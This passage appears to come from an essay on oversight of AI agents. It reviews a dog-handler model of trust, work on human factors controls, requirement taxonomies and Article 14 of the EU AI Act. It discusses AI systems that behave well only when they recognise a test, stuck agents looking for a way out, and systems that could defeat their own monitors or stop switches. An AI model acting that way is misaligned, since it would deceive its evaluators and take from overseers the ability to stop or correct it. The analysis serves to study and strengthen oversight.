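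- They bear responsibility for what the system does, as a dog handler does for a dog.
- After a deployment, they help technicians find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining.

The model improves on most of the team-player literature because it starts from a partner that may act against its handler's wishes. It also gives someone the duty to say no and the experience to know when to do so. The on-call staff at OpenAI who let the June run continue might have judged it differently if they had spent months watching stuck agents look for a way out.

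Wood lists several ways the comparison with dogs fails. A fault in networked software can spread across many platforms at once, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. AI systems also fail for different reasons, such as poisoned training data, and a single error is more likely to indicate a wider defect. Handlers may become too fond of a machine that the army needs them to sacrifice. It is also unclear how an AI system could be sincere, even if its designers programmed it to show signs of sincerity.

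The last of these deserves more attention than Wood gives it. Wood uses a scheme by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, which divides trust into judgments that someone is capable, reliable, sincere and ethical. According to Wood, an opaque weapon that worked as intended in every test would count as capable and reliable, and if it always held back when targets were unclear, people might reasonably call it ethical. But these judgments depend on the tests being representative. A system that recognized the tests could earn all three descriptions by behaving well only during them. Sincerity would rule this out, but it is the one quality of the four that Wood doubts a machine can have.

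A handler also understands a dog through signs it doesn't produce for an audience, such as a stiff tail or a change in breathing, whereas a language model composes everything it tells its user. Long familiarity with the model may therefore teach a handler a lot about its usual mistakes but little about an objective it has no occasion to show. Wood would probably answer that this is why handlers should be present during training, when the system has had less practice at looking good. That is a fair reply for an army that trains its own systems, but the fleet manager rents a finished assistant. Wood says that someone who buys a trained dog cannot expect to use it fully responsibly, and the fleet manager is in a similar position.

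The number of agents is a further obstacle. A dog handler has one dog, but about 1,200 agents exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face, too many for anyone to develop a feel for each. They were copies of only a few models, however, so someone who knew those models well might have known what to expect from them under pressure.

The muzzle and the leash may be the most useful part of the comparison. Handlers restrain even dogs they know well. Wood mentions both mainly as metaphors for the decision to let a system act. Literal muzzles and leashes are external enforcement, and a strong leash helps even a handler with good instincts.

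Wood concludes that handlers should eventually stop being wary of these systems and regard them as collaborators, even though the systems are not agents, because that attitude brings both respect and care. This is an odd conclusion for an argument that began with a partner who might disobey. It makes sense if greater familiarity always justifies greater trust, as it does with most dogs.

### Hancock's warning and Salmon's controls

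The proposals so far concern what an operator should do. Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, worries that there may be no operator able to act. *Avoiding adverse autonomous agent actions* (2022) considers harmful events caused by autonomous systems, including threats to human existence. Hancock expects neither the benevolent future that optimists describe nor the machine takeover of popular fiction, but he thinks people have not yet set the ground rules that would help them avoid a takeover. His earlier paper, *Imposing limits on autonomous systems* (2017), defines autonomous systems as ones that learn and permanently change what they can do, so that their actions become less determinate over time. If that is right, a machine that meets every requirement at delivery may later stop meeting them.

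In a commentary published with Hancock's article, Paul Salmon, also a human factors researcher, shares Hancock's concern and argues that controls are urgently needed. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, Salmon, Carden and Hancock (2021) had already sorted such controls into three groups: those that apply to the people who design and develop advanced AI, those built into the system, and those in its surroundings, such as regulation, operating procedures and monitoring.

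Engineers may complain that this is too general to build from, and it is less specific than a KAoS policy or a coactive design table. Its supporters can reply that human factors experts have usually arrived after the accidents, and that waiting for a detailed specification would mean arriving late again. The division is also useful because controls built into the system, such as a moral rule or a decision procedure, may go wrong along with its objectives, while controls in its surroundings need not. A safety plan that relies mostly on built-in controls therefore offers less protection than its length suggests.

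### Requirement lists and Article 14

Designers are more likely to consult a checklist than a debate in a journal, so it matters whether checklists include these concerns. In 2018 MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, published a guide to human-machine teaming. The guide groups its requirements under ten themes: observability, predictability, directing attention, exploring the solution space, adaptability, directability, calibrated trust, common ground, information presentation and design process. Several of these themes come from the team-player tradition. One requirement is that a system let the operator override it and assume partial or full manual control. No theme is devoted to whether the machine pursues the goals it was given.

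The National Academies came closer in 2022, when their committee noted that the literature assumes a shared goal and warned that goals may diverge. But this was an observation in a research agenda, and the report's 57 research objectives are not design requirements. Chiou and Lee list five priorities that a later US Navy workshop picked from those objectives: better measures of team effectiveness, better testbeds, new ways to share tasks, AI that is aware of its human teammate, and development teams focused on human-AI teams. None of the five addresses the person's knowledge of the machine's aims.

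*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent compilation. Researchers from NASA Ames and the University of Manchester extracted 361 requirements from 14 sources, including the MITRE guide and standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization, and sorted them into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. The counts in the table below are theirs, and the last column applies the distinctions from earlier sections.

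| Subcategory | Requirements | What it gives an operator who doubts the robot |
|---|---|---|
| System status visibility | 35 | The robot's account of its state |
| Decision transparency | 23 | The robot's account of its reasons |
| Override and shut-down | 11 | A limit, if the robot cannot block it |
| Environmental factors | 11 | Some external enforcement, such as safeguards around the work area |
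| Human performance monitoring | 9 | Nothing, since here the robot monitors the person |

The researchers found no requirement in these sources for anyone to monitor the robot's performance. Several of the five experts they interviewed suggested adding such a category, and a second collection of 448 requirements contained some that would fit it. The many requirements on status and explanation can help an operator learn about the robot, but most of that information comes from the robot itself.

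Mavridou and colleagues excluded sources that dealt only with shared goals or joint intentions in older multi-agent research, and they kept only requirements that support work toward a common objective. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that 14 sources considered intent and left it out. The selection was reasonable, because they wanted concrete statements that an engineer could verify. But any list compiled this way assumes a common objective, so an engineer who uses it to check a specification for gaps will not notice that the specification makes the same assumption.

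Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

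The article doesn't mention the system's objectives, which is partly a strength because an overseer who notices an anomaly can stop the system without first proving its cause. The article's weakness is that it doesn't specify what must supply the information or carry out the stop. A system that reports its own anomalies and halts when asked would appear to satisfy the wording, and so would one with a separate monitor and a power switch it cannot access. A regulator could argue that oversight is not "effective" if the system can defeat it, and that reading would require external enforcement without changing the law.

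No regulator can test that argument under Article 14 for some time. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, for systems in listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery.
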